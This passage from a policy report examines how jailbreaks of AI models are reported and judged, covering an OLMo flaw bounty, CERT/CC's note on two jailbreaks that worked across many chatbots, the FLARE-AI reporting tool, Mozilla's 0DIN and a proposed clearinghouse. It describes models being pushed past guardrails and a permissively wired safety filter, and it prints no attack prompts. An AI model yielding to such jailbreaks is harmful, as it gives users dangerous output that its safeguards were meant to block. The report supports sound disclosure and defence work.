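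Staff from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each finding was significant, supported by the evidence and in violation of the model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and measured performance. The organisers had deliberately filled the documentation with claims no model could meet, so the number of successful reports is poor evidence of how often an ordinary model falls short of its documentation.

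Most submissions tried to get past OLMo's guardrails. The judges at first rejected single prompts that produced something harmful, because one bad answer doesn't show a systematic failure. During the first day they added a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a wider problem. Participants then sent so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them.

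The initial refusals and the later change frustrated one participant, a security engineer. He kept going, produced the broader evidence the judges wanted and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 awards. His experience suggests that small payments can draw out better evidence, if the bounty limits them from the start. Changing the rules halfway through would cause more trouble in a permanent programme, where people might have spent weeks on their reports.

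Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card could be read as supporting that use, so the judges accepted the point and changed the card to rule it out. The change helps users who read the card, but it also shows a weakness in judging a model by its documentation, since a developer can resolve a violation by promising less. If a company that received an exploit jailbreak stopped claiming that its model refuses to write exploits, attackers could still use the jailbreak.

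The exercise gives some support to the argument that a judge needs inside knowledge. OLMo ran with a separate filter, WildGuard, which the organisers had connected in a more permissive way than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system instructed OLMo to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. Participants could not see this setting, and it made jailbreaks easier. But the judges discovered the problem only while processing the reports, so a developer may not know how its own safeguards work until outsiders test them.

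The organisers also recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. An independent grader could ask for a similar record. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with the judges and helped participants improve rejected reports. The developer and its partner still made the decisions, so the exercise tested a way of judging reports more than the use of independent judges.

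### What seven companies told a coordinator

CERT/CC, a long-established coordinator for software flaws, has already handled jailbreaks that affected several companies. Its vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers two techniques that worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC considered each technique low in severity on its own, but thought their reach increased the risk. The note lists seven companies that CERT/CC notified before publishing it on 25 April 2025.

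| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | A "traditional jailbreak attack" |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April 2025 | 17 | None |

CERT/CC also names Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but its note lists no response from Microsoft. It says various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement. The others may have told CERT/CC about their fixes privately, so readers can't tell which companies changed their services.

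DeepSeek's reply combines a fact with a judgement. The report included what looked like the model's internal parameters and system prompt. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. DeepSeek was best placed to know this because it could compare the output with the real parameters and prompt. It also concluded that the finding was a jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving its safeguards. An outsider could accept that nothing had leaked and still think the jailbreak needed an urgent fix.

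The note lists DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", even though CERT/CC's description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. The contradiction is worse in CERT/CC's machine-readable record of the case, where DeepSeek is the only company with a status, again "not affected". An automated tool could therefore treat DeepSeek as safe from the first jailbreak, even though DeepSeek was the only company that had publicly called the finding a jailbreak.

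These status labels suit ordinary software, where a product either contains a flaw or doesn't. A record of a jailbreak needs at least two entries, one for whether the technique worked and one for whether the developer considers it a vulnerability. DeepSeek could then have answered yes to the first and no to the second.

Even so, the two people who found these jailbreaks got much more from CERT/CC than most people get when they report one to a company. Seven developers received a warning, and the public can see the dates and which developers gave no statement, though CERT/CC could not make them respond.

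### Standard reports and shared disclosure

Without a coordinator, the person who finds a widely shared weakness has to tell each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

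Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the proposed remedy to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share findings. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, puts much of this into practice.

A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but the reporter can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive it. The reporter makes the final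 choice, or can download the report and send it independently.

CERT/CC is one possible recipient of jailbreak reports. Its staff and an AI incident team at the same institute will review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure among the affected companies when they think it is justified. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says they can issue CVE identifiers as well as vulnerability notes. A note seems more likely for most jailbreaks, because the CVE rules discourage assigning identifiers to bypasses of imperfect detection. CERT/CC's record of the 2025 jailbreaks contains no CVE identifier.

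FLARE-AI is too new to have much of a track record. Before the launch, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, which helped the team remove confusing terms and add missing options. At launch, the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations, and Zhu and colleagues did not say how many reports it had delivered. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up triage.

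### Mozilla's outside bounty

Mozilla's 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) already grades jailbreaks of many other companies' models. It runs a bounty and coordinates disclosure. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework scores severity, and researchers can use a public calculator to estimate a score before submitting. A separate Social Impact Score measures harm to society, and a third system rates harmful nude imagery. Separate scores make sense because a jailbreak can be offensive or socially damaging without helping anyone carry out an attack.

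0DIN's index page lists 31 public disclosures, and 29 of their titles refer to multiple models. Some of those models may come from the same developer, and 0DIN may not have published everything it received. The list still suggests that many jailbreaks affect more than one model, which strengthens the case for shared disclosure.

As an outsider, 0DIN may not be able to examine a developer's logs or tell why a classifier failed. It may also be biased in the opposite direction from a developer, since it offers a scanner and a threat-intelligence service to organisations worried about such attacks. An outside judge is more credible if it publishes its method, as 0DIN does, so that others can check surprising scores.

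### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would verify reporters' identities and accept submissions all year. Its staff would grade each finding against a common rubric, written with input from the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to check dangerous answers. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allowed reasonable time for repairs.

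The clearinghouse would also help developers share fixes, for example by securely hosting data for training classifiers. After the embargo, the reporter could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the participating developers. The public would get figures on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

Such a body could help settle arguments about capability gain. It could run comparisons like Anthropic's replication test, giving every model the same number of attempts, and then notify any other company whose safeguards had failed. If Ines's prompt worked on three companies' models, all three would hear about it, and none could lower its own grade merely by pointing to the other two.

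The clearinghouse's weak point would be its dependence on developers for both money and much of its access. A company unhappy with its grades could withdraw, leaving the clearinghouse to judge that company's models from the outside. Long-term funding agreements would reduce the risk, as would a rule that the clearinghouse names any developer that leaves.

### Safe harbour for reporters

Independent judging is of little use if people are afraid to submit reports. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports. With the others, someone reporting a jailbreak may have to give their name while describing tests that broke the developer's usage policy.

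McGregor and colleagues call for safe-harbour policies that protect independent testing even where a developer has no formal reporting programme. These policies should mention jailbreaks explicitly and protect researchers' access to their accounts during a dispute, since a suspended researcher can't gather evidence for an appeal.

A developer's promise binds only that developer. If Ines ran her exploit on someone else's server without permission, the model's developer could not protect her from the server's owner or from prosecutors. Child sexual abuse material is a harder case, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. FLARE-AI refuses such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

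### What the US government offers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches.

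The order does not mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model found a flaw in a widely used library, the flaw would fall within the clearinghouse's purpose, but the order does not direct the clearinghouse to deal with the jailbreak. The library's maintainers might get help while the safeguard stayed broken.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. An official quoted by Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, said that engineers from industry and government would sort, prioritise and fix vulnerabilities together, without duplicating effort. The White House declined to name the companies involved. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that participation is voluntary and creates no duty to report.

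In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts call the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but think the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. It could also be a useful precedent for jailbreaks, if companies are willing to share unpatched flaws with a body that includes their competitors.

Two other parts of the order are relevant to outside findings. One directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. This could give officials the access they need to check a developer's claims. However, the process for assessing a model's cyber abilities is classified, so outside researchers might never see the results. The other part directs the Attorney General to prioritise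 prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It does not create an exception for good-faith research or make it a crime to jailbreak a model.

European law also deals more with harm than with early warnings from researchers, who often find a jailbreak before anyone has been hurt. Longpre and colleagues point to the incident-reporting rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. They add that FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for the EU AI Office or other regulators, though its developers could extend it to do so.

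### Leaks, cost and disagreement

A body that collected working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally by default. A clearinghouse that grades findings and hosts training data would find central storage harder to avoid. It could store prompts separately from harmful answers, delete what it no longer needs and let specialists inspect biology-related material only on its own machines. Gold Eagle faces a similar problem with software flaws. When it launched, the government had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

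If reports stay with developers, no single organization holds them all, but they can still leak. A reporter who has to contact twelve companies sends the same dangerous material to twelve inboxes, and one who gets no answer may post it online. The developer's own channel is probably safer for a jailbreak that affects a single model, but a well-protected coordinator may expose fewer copies of one that works on almost every model.

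The amount of work depends heavily on who screens reports first. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum said that rising numbers of software reports were already adding work at every stage, from triage to repair. A tool that makes it easy to send a report to twelve companies also makes it easy to send them a bad one. Suppose people file 100 worthless reports, and each takes ten minutes to dismiss. One coordinator would spend about 17 hours on them, but twelve companies working separately would spend 200 hours in total. FLARE-AI therefore needs someone to screen reports before they go out to multiple companies, and CERT/CC can do this for reports that come through it.

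The OLMo judges limited their workload by starting with quick checks and fully reviewing only the reports that passed. They compared each full review to a small scientific peer review. They also recommended a reputation system, so that people with a record of good reports get attention sooner. That would save money, but a newcomer with a serious finding could wait longer, so urgent categories would need a separate route.

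Independent graders will sometimes disagree. The OLMo judges found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, and that some material is illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. They could consult legal and other experts at the event, but a clearinghouse covering every subject would need many more. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because graders can settle some disputes by running the code.

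Two graders could score each serious report separately and record their reasons before comparing results. If they disagreed about a fact, such as whether an older model can write the same exploit, another test might resolve it. If they disagreed about how much harm the code could do, the clearinghouse could use the higher score to set the response deadline and give the developer both scores, so that Ines and the developer would at least know what they disagreed about.
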